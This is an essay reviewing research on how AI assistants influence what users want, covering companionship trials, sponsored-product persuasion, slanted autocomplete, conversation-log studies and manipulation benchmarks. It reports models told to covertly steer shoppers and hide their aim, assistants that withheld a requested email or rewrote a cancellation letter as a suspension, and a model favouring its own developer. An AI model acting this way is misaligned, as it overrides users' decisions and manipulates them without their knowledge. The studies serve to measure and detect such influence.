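If people wanted more of an assistant only because they had learned how good it was, we would expect them to keep enjoying it at least as much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether enjoyment declines with use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user through behavior such as joking, expressing emotions and showing interest in them.

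They did this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour. Each of the five versions added a different multiple, λ, of the vector, from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest). The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like one with λ of about 0.28. They chose the model's manner deliberately but didn't tell it to make people want companionship, so the trial falls somewhere between directed and undirected influence.

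After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer models and grown to like the colder ones. They never found the warmer models more helpful. Yet by the end of the month, people who had talked to warmer models scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial intentions. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the model's warmth had no detectable effect on their intentions a month later.

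Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at moderate warmth (λ of about 0.5), and the warmest model put some people off. So ordinary models are already close to the warmth that has the largest effect. Kirk and colleagues also point out that developers often train models on people's ratings of short conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

Some of the evidence for growing attachment is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster with warmer models, but most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. People may feel sad when anything pleasant ends. The researchers also report that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. But about 25% would show this pattern if both trends went up or down at random. Comparing models is more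 informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer model instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

After a month, participants' lives had not measurably improved, and the model's warmth had made no detectable difference to their anxiety and depression, general well-being, loneliness or social contact. Participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

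Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence of a changed want that new information doesn't easily explain. Participants wanted more of something they were enjoying less and that had not visibly helped them. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes without much pleasure is in a similar position, although the effects here were far smaller. However, wanting an AI companion is a specific desire, and it doesn't follow that participants came to weigh money, family or career differently.

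### What personalisation adds

Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model access to earlier conversations had no effect on how much people liked it, though an assistant that remembers its user might be expected to have more influence. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study that looked at memory more closely, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a model for advice about relationships. One version of the model had summaries of the person's previous conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

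Participants felt closer to the model each day and rated it as more competent and useful. These changes happened at about the same rate with all three versions. By the end, participants were also more willing to say it is acceptable to seek friendship or care from a chatbot. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, but the study had no comparison group without AI, so some of the change might have come from thinking about relationships for a week or from answering the same questions every day.

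Participants also reported how comfortable they felt asking other people for advice. Their comfort fell if their model had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations, but stayed about the same if it had the questionnaire profile. The researchers suggest that a model working from a profile seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This explanation is a guess, and comfort was only one of many outcomes measured. But the fall in the other two groups is consistent with the month-long ChatGPT experiment, where people who discussed personal topics became less likely to choose a human.

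Personalisation had a clearer effect when the model was trying to persuade. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked the shares of three drug companies, discussed them with a model, and ranked them again. The researchers told the model to argue for a ranking they had assigned in advance, so this was directed influence. In half the conversations, the model tied its arguments to facts about the person, such as their job, age, income and values. In those conversations, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% in the others.

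The extra changes in ranking do not necessarily mean that personalisation changed what people cared about, even though the model drew on the same evidence about the companies in both cases. A fact about someone's life can be a good reason to rank shares differently. An investor close to retirement has less time to recover from a loss, and a reminder of this may lead them to a better decision. People's ratings of how likely they were to buy each share also changed by about the same amount with and without personalisation, so some of the extra changes in ranking may have been between shares that people found almost equally attractive.

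The experiment is more useful as a test of whether people's opinions of an AI show that it has influenced them. Personalising the arguments made no detectable difference to how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy people found the model, or to whether they would use it again. People who saw personalised arguments did report feeling more influenced, so asking directly about influence revealed a difference that the other ratings missed. But the model's ranking was on the screen next to their own, which made the influence easy to notice. People who use an AI as a thinking partner have no such recommendation to compare with their own views. Participants' ratings of the model did not predict whose values had shifted, and a company that tracked only user satisfaction would have had no sign of the change.

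## Does an assistant steer people by choosing what they see?

An assistant can change what a user chooses even if it recommends nothing and the user's wants stay the same. It has to choose which options to list, which considerations to raise and which wording to offer. When a user delegates a task, it also chooses how to carry out the user's decision. Choosing which options and considerations to present is agenda control as Bachrach and Baratz described it. Choosing the wording and how to carry out a decision is similar, because the user mostly reacts to what the assistant presents.

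### Four ways to change a choice

If the assistant in the job example leaves remote work off its list, a user whose weight w on pay is 0.5 will choose to stay, which they rate at 7, and miss remote work, which they rate at 7.5.

Leaving out a consideration can do more damage. Suppose the employer has refused remote work, and shortly before the deadline the assistant asks only about money. If the user then compares the options on pay alone, the job scores 8 and staying scores 5, so the user applies. If anyone had mentioned the partner, the user would have stayed. The weight w hasn't changed, since a single reminder would still reverse the decision.

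The assistant may also draft the user's emails. The user may mean to ask an employer about remote work, but the draft may say how much they look forward to relocating. If the user sends it because it reads well, the employer will have no reason to offer an alternative. Or the user may tell the assistant to decline the job, and the assistant may instead write a polite letter asking for two more weeks to decide.

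Repetition could turn any of these into preference shaping. Someone who never sees remote work on a list may stop hoping to have both the salary and the partner, like Elster's fox with the grapes. Someone who answers questions about money every week may come to think that career decisions are about money. Someone who keeps signing enthusiastic emails may conclude that they are enthusiastic, since self-perception theory holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Experiments with writing assistants give some support to this last possibility, but only over the short term.

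### Getting onto the list

Shoppers can choose only among the products they consider, and an assistant's answer often supplies that set. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls it a "generated set" and notes that the brands in it and their order may vary when people repeat a question.

In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for the marketing-analytics company Scrunch AI, studied volunteers' browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand that the user had shown no recent interest in, the user searched for it on Google within a week in 7.2% of cases, compared with 2.9% in matched earlier weeks. Searches for similar brands that the answer didn't name rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so a general interest in the product explains little of the increase. A brand's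 position in the answer made no reliable difference. However, the assistant might have named a brand because the user was already becoming interested in it, and the data don't include purchases.

### Placement and argument

Experiments are better at establishing cause. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is an early proof of concept. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a GPT-4-based shopping assistant that had instructions to steer them subtly towards one without lying. Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. About 39% noticed no steering, but the assistant also influenced those who did.

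Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set up something closer to a real shop in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

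Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot, based on one of five leading models, that displayed books in a row they could swipe through. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three versions, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books, and varied how open it was about this.

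Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Their detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. They could also swap their book for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers explained the experiment.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
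|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot argues for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people picked sponsored books when the chatbot only listed those books first. Telling the chatbot to argue for them more than doubled the rate, to 61.2%. If 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the chatbot redirected about half of the other 80%.

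Agenda control may matter more than the comparison between placement and persuasion suggests. Placement changed only the order of the books, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot leaves some out. Much of what the chatbot did to persuade people was also selective. It wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, gave the others flat descriptions, and raised more caveats about them. The caveats and flat descriptions predicted participants' choices better than anything the chatbot did to promote the sponsored books. These are only correlations, since the models varied their tactics from one conversation to the next, but they suggest that much of the effect came from choosing which merits and faults to mention.

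An assistant may also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test on 40 cases with simulated shoppers. A model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after one-sided ones. In all 12 additional cases, another product suited the shopper better. No people took part, so the test shows only that the method can work on a model.

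The book experiment gives little reason to think that anybody's taste in books changed. Between 30% and 39% of participants in each condition kept their book instead of taking a dollar, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced genuine conviction, but most people in every condition took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. They may have found several books about equally appealing, so that a little persuasion was enough to change their choice. They may also have believed the chatbot's exaggerations, which were far more common in its descriptions of sponsored books.

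### Suggested wording

Writing tools provide better evidence that selection can affect what people think as well as what they do. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided, while the others used a GPT-3 autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical tool had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Even when the tool contradicted their own views, only 30% of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

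Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing in schools moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second, the researchers asked people for their opinions weeks beforehand. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted tool then shifted towards the tool's side, while the control group's didn't change.

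The first experiment also included people who read the tool's arguments as a list before writing. Their attitudes changed less, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. Self-perception theory could explain the rest, but so could the discomfort of having written something one doesn't believe, or one side's arguments coming to mind more easily. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations.

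In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) used 19 interviews and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions to study how people use such tools. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often while the writer was still thinking. Writers began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. One writer said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the tool. Writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they did not control which ideas the tool suggested.

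Suggested topics also appeared in the text people typed themselves. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words on that topic typed by the writer. Some of this correlation must come from people's writing shaping the suggestions, because the tool continued whatever they had already written. But that can't explain why people with the critical tool wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable tool wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting by the news media, which may not tell people what to think but strongly influence which topics they think about.

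The researchers had deliberately slanted all of these tools. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary writing help from Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which were not told to favour a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, and a model then wrote its own version from their rating, notes or full text. Participants were asked to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know AI was involved judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, from the AI versions than from the writers' own paragraphs.

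This shows that undirected help can change the views people present as their own. If writing something makes people more likely to believe it, as the experiments with slanted tools suggest, ordinary writing help could gradually make users' views more extreme. But Röttger and colleagues didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions changed.

### Do warnings and labels help?

In the book experiment, the share of people who picked a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when they saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on every promoted book. That difference could easily be chance, although with samples of about 400 a true reduction of 12 points is also plausible. The labels doubled detection scores, but only to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. The labels also may not have helped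 more because they don't reveal that the chatbot is underselling the other books.

Warnings about autocomplete did no better. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others right afterwards. Both groups' attitudes shifted as much as those of people who weren't told. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues tried disclaimers saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The disclaimers didn't make people edit the AI's text more often or make them less likely to prefer it.

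In one experiment, disclosing a chatbot's instructions to users reduced its influence on their attitudes. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label identifying the chatbot as an AI on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Attitudes moved only 6.3 points in another group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

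This notice may have worked because it was specific. It told people what the chatbot would try to make them think and how, whereas a general warning about bias leaves them to find the bias themselves. People may also find it easier to resist influence on a policy, because they often already have an opinion about it, than on the books in a large catalogue, most of which they have no opinion about. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

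Disclosure is worth having but a weak remedy on its own. Even the successful notice left half of the effect in place. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to such notices, and companies could also describe their aims misleadingly. The chatbot in the book experiment was less persuasive when told to hide its aim, but people still picked sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance.

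Undirected influence is harder to address because there is no sponsor or instruction to disclose. Röttger and colleagues had a model write several versions of a paragraph and automatically selected the one closest to the writer's own stance. This reduced the increase in apparent extremity by 54.6%, while telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect. But writers preferred the AI's version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, so a company competing for users has a reason not to adopt the method.

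### Carrying out the user's decision

Many assistants now act for people as well as advise them. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) studied what happens when a user changes course after a long conversation. In one test, a simulated executive discussed an employee's removal with a model for ten rounds, then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4, and in most of the others it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Five of the six models also received the request without the earlier conversation and always wrote the message, so the history made the difference. When the models complied, 36% of the messages still contained changes the executive hadn't requested, such as an added apology.

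In another test, the user decided during the conversation not to take their company public and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45 responses, and in the other 36 it wrote one that presented the decision as a pause or delay.

Yang tested whether people would notice a substitution like this by giving 360 participants a scripted assistant and an imaginary $10,000 investment. They first wrote a letter with the assistant recommending the investment to others. Then a major investor pulled out, and participants decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 of the 60 sent it. These participants were no more likely than those who received the correct letter to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to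 change their mind.

Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, even though they had sent a letter that contradicted this. The other 34 said they now wanted to suspend the investment. Of everyone shown the substituted letter, 70% ended up favouring suspension, compared with 43% of those whose assistant wrote the cancellation letter. The substituted letter may have changed what people wanted, or they may have sent it because they read it and liked the idea. Yang asked what they wanted only after they had sent it, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Participants could request changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves, which may have made them more likely to send the wrong one.

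Open resistance had the opposite effect. When the assistant questioned the decision before writing anything, 47% to 60% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% when it complied at once. But every letter sent after this questioning did what the user had asked. An assistant that objects openly may therefore annoy or even obstruct users, but they at least know that it disagrees.

Users can inspect even less when they let the assistant choose for them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports a test in which models picked one of three products. Depending on the model, a product's chance of being picked rose by 42 to 57 percentage points if it was the cheapest and by 74 to 98 if it was the highest rated. A user who cares little about price could easily end up with a cheap product, because the model would apply its own emphasis on price instead of theirs.

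### Every answer has to select

A defender of assistants can object that every answer leaves out almost everything. An assistant that listed every job, flat and argument would be useless, and Bhat and colleagues accept that any writing assistant must choose which framings and examples to present. If selection were itself a harm, the ordinary work of librarians and newspaper editors would be harmful too.

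The objection is right about selection itself. Longer lists don't reliably lead to better choices. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, AI shopping agents made worse purchases when they received more search results. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were available, and tended to accept early proposals.

Selecting what users see is not harmful in itself, but some selections may be. To show that a selection is harmful, an investigator has to specify a baseline to compare it with, and researchers have used several.

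| Baseline | Example | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Randomly sponsored books | Whatever the assistant leaves out regardless of sponsorship |
| The opposite push | Steering towards the other of two products | Influence that both versions share |
| The person unaided | The writer's own paragraph | Treats welcome help as distortion |
| The person's own ratings | Remote work in the job example | Changes in the ratings themselves |

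Assigning sponsorship at random is a good way to isolate the effect of promotion, but a random list would be a poor standard for judging advice, because ordinary human taste would count as a bias. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared choices from lists, including one of 150 films, with random picks. Both people's own choices and those AI agents made for them were more popular and less varied than the random picks.

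The writer's own paragraph seems a fairer baseline for a writing tool. However, readers also found the AI's versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and writers welcomed such changes. People may want the tool to produce something different from what they would have written alone. In shopping, the unaided choice isn't neutral either, since the alternative to a chatbot is often a search page with sponsored results.

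The person's own ratings work better for lists of options, because nobody has to decide what a neutral list would contain. In the job example, remote work beats both alternatives at any w between 0.4 and 1, so an assistant that knew about remote work and didn't mention it has let down any user whose weight is in that range. Leaving out a job in a city where the user would hate to live does them no harm.

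This standard becomes less reliable when the assistant repeatedly selects what the user sees. If weeks of questions about money raise w, the user's new ratings will make the assistant's service look good, for the same reason that consent given afterwards is unreliable. An investigator then needs a control group and ratings from before the conversations.

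## Can it be found in conversation logs or by testing the model alone?

If a trial follows people for weeks, the company may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. Other evidence is quicker to get. Companies keep logs of real conversations, researchers can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, and users can say what they noticed. In the job example, an investigator would look in this evidence for signs that the assistant had raised w, the weight the user puts on pay.

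### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call someone disempowered if the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their hypothetical example of an inauthentic value judgment would be a weight change. Someone knows that a forest matters ecologically, but an assistant has pressured them, without their realising it, into putting economic needs first.

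Transcripts rarely reveal a person's authentic values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each conversation from none to severe in three categories, and also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Category | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms that government agents are stalking the user | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
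| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on the assistant to say who is right or wrong | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user sends a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

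This search could easily miss the job example. The value judgment category covers users who ask for moral verdicts, for instance on whether a partner is manipulative. The user with the job offer asks for help thinking, and an assistant that responds with questions about their career may seem to be helping them clarify their own values, which counts as "none" under the scheme. The lack of confirmed cases isn't reassuring either, because Sharma and colleagues could confirm a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a user who gladly takes the job wouldn't do so.

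To study earlier months, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a move towards more personal subjects can't fully explain the rise. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the sharp increase, but the change took place over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent in fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

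Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but almost by definition, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these cases. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a distressed user may have approved of the assistant's kindness rather than its risky advice. Even so, a company that trains its models on user approval can't count on users to rate such conversations poorly.

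### Asking a model to decide

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people phrase personal questions. Someone who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" leaves the decision to the model, while someone who asks for a few ways of choosing fitness goals keeps the decision. The researchers call requests that hand over a judgment, a decision or the substance of a message "oracle" use. They looked for it in about 68,000 public prompts and in 140,834 messages that 52 Americans donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories.

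In the donated messages from December 2022 to August 2026, oracle use made up a growing share of personal questions. People increasingly asked models to make decisions and interpret situations, and less often asked for a range of options. The trends were weaker in the public prompts. When the researchers compared each kind of request with all prompts in the larger public dataset, only the increase in requests for interpretation was statistically significant.

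Before seeing an analysis of their messages, the 52 donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 correctly named their most common use, and the donors tended to underestimate how often they asked for answers. After seeing the analysis, 35 expressed surprise, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount and 4 too little. Nineteen said they intended to rely on it less for judgments and decisions.

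The donors' dissatisfaction deserves weight because they were reacting to their own behaviour rather than to a hypothetical case. But some of their discomfort may have come from the report's labels for the two styles, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would want a high score for the first. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished the study, and those who were already uneasy about their use may have been the most curious to see the results. Oracle use also doesn't show that a want has changed. A person can ask a model whether to take a job, dislike the answer and realise that they wanted to stay in their current one.

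### The comparison that logs lack

A log can at best provide one of the two probabilities in Dahl's formula, p₁, the one with the influence. If 60 of 100 users accept a job after an assistant dwells on pay, the log doesn't show how many of the 100 would have accepted if the assistant hadn't dwelt on it.

Comparing them with users whose assistant said little about pay doesn't solve this. An assistant may talk about pay because users keep bringing it up, and those users are more likely to take a better-paid job anyway. Comparing a user's early messages with their later ones doesn't work either, because the user's rent may have gone up in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not see influence that builds up over weeks.

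Larger logs would have the same problem, but random assignment would solve it. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the chatbots' behaviour. They would have needed another measure, such as choices between new options, to find out whether users' wants had also changed.

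### Scoring a model's tactics

Researchers can also leave users out and test the model. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for dark patterns, which are design tricks that get people to do things they didn't intend. They wrote 660 prompts to elicit six kinds of behaviour:

- favouring the developer's own products
- encouraging a false sense of friendship to keep users
- flattering users or confirming what they already think
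- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it

Fourteen models, the newest from 2024, answered each prompt once, and three language models judged the answers. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of answers on average, from 13% for flattery to 79% for changes of meaning. The prompts were adversarial, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. Producing harmful content, such as advice on committing a crime, also doesn't necessarily influence what the user wants.

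Later benchmarks are broader. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples in seven categories of harm, and *CogManip* (2026) tests multi-turn conversations because most earlier benchmarks tested single replies. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test named "Avoid Value Manipulation", which sounds closest to influence over wants. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst on that test, so a good total score can hide a poor result on value manipulation.

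Results also depend on the setting and on when the test is run. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that rates of manipulation vary widely with the scenario and the structure of the prompt. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for putting the same questions to models every day or week, because companies can change a model without announcing it. Their project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion, and the rise disappeared a week later. A single test could have missed it, though repeated tests can't establish why it happened.

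A more basic problem is that influence doesn't require a recognisable tactic. Suppose the assistant in the job example mentions pay sixty times and the partner four times, without guilt, flattery or false urgency. A judge looking for tactics would find each remark true and relevant and give the assistant a perfect score, even if the remarks together changed what the user cares about. The judge could also mark a model down for tactics that have no effect, since the Google DeepMind researchers found that using more manipulative techniques did not clearly change more minds.

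### Changing one detail of the question

Researchers can find some influence of this kind by asking a model nearly the same question twice and comparing the answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this with a question about a job offer. The user has an interesting job, and another company has offered them a role leading a team, with slightly higher pay but less interesting work. They ask only for relevant research papers, with short summaries. The researchers varied the companies, which should make no difference to the findings in the literature.

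Anthropic's models answered differently depending on whether Anthropic was offering the user a job or already employed them. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user already worked there. Its summaries of the paper also supported leaving more strongly when Anthropic made the offer, with an average score of 60 out of 100 compared with 53. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company, and Google's showed a slight bias against theirs. A user who saw only one of these answers would notice nothing unusual, although Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about offers from Anthropic.

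This method works only if researchers can think of a detail that should be irrelevant. If an assistant dwells on pay whichever company is involved, changing the company won't reveal this. In the original job example, a researcher could reverse the options, so that staying pays more and moving brings the user closer to their partner. An assistant that talks mostly about pay in both versions favours pay, while one that switches to talking about the partner favours moving. The test would show what the assistant emphasises, but not whether the emphasis is excessive or would change what anybody wants.

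### Public deliberation as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tried to separate good influence from bad by comparing models with deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, about half on how chatbots should behave and the rest on subjects such as voting, energy and taxes. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, either about one of these subjects or, in the control group, about travel.

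The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to change after these conversations in a similar way to how it changed after deliberation, while the control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues treat the similarity as initial evidence that the models' influence was desirable. Unlike deliberation, however, the conversations with models did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

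A correlation between average changes is weak evidence of good influence. Suppose deliberation changes support for four proposals by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, while a model changes it by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, even though the model raises support for every proposal by two points more than deliberation does, and raises support for the first when deliberation lowers it. The averages also don't show how the model changed people's minds, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge.

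Deliberation also involves power, because the experts who choose what goes into the briefing material exercise the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no such choice is free of bias. They add that polls go out of date, that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and that a model might sometimes influence people for the better where deliberation would not.

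The standard is even harder to apply to private wants. Citizens have to settle on one energy policy for everybody, so it makes sense to ask what a representative group would think after discussing it. But each person can have a different value of w, so if a random sample of Americans deliberated for a weekend and decided that careers should come before partners, that would be no reason for this user to agree.

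### What users notice

Asking users is useful if they can tell when an assistant is influencing them, or if someone can help them see it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. They had 488 people seek advice from a model instructed to pursue a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone asking about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under its replies named the kind of pressure, and users could click to see the suspect words, an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it.

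Participants with DISARM moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those without it, which fits the earlier finding that specific disclosures work better than general warnings. But the researchers measured agreement with a statement right after the conversation, so they tested resistance to changes in belief rather than changes in wants. The notice may also have made people distrust everything the chatbot said. Putting the same notice and some false tags on an honest assistant would show whether people also reject good advice.

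DISARM also relied on information that an outsider wouldn't have. Before each reply, the model recorded which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface displayed this plan. Two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11.

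Without such help, people notice some pressure but can't always identify it. In preliminary interviews for DISARM, many participants recognised the chatbot's intent without the interface, and the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. One participant felt "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Ratings of a conversation are an even poorer guide to its influence. Participants in the deliberation study rated the six models quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, although the models' effects on their opinions hardly differed.

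In the job example, DISARM would have no tactic to tag. A simpler interface could show the user how often each subject has come up, without anyone having to decide what counts as manipulation. But the conversations may also have affected how the user judges that record.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an assistant has wrongly influenced users in 1 conversation in 1,000, and a detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not a conversation is affected. For 100,000 conversations, the results are:

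| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unaffected | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. In general, if a proportion π of conversations is affected, the detector catches a proportion t of them, and it wrongly flags a proportion f of the others, then the share of correct alarms is

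tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

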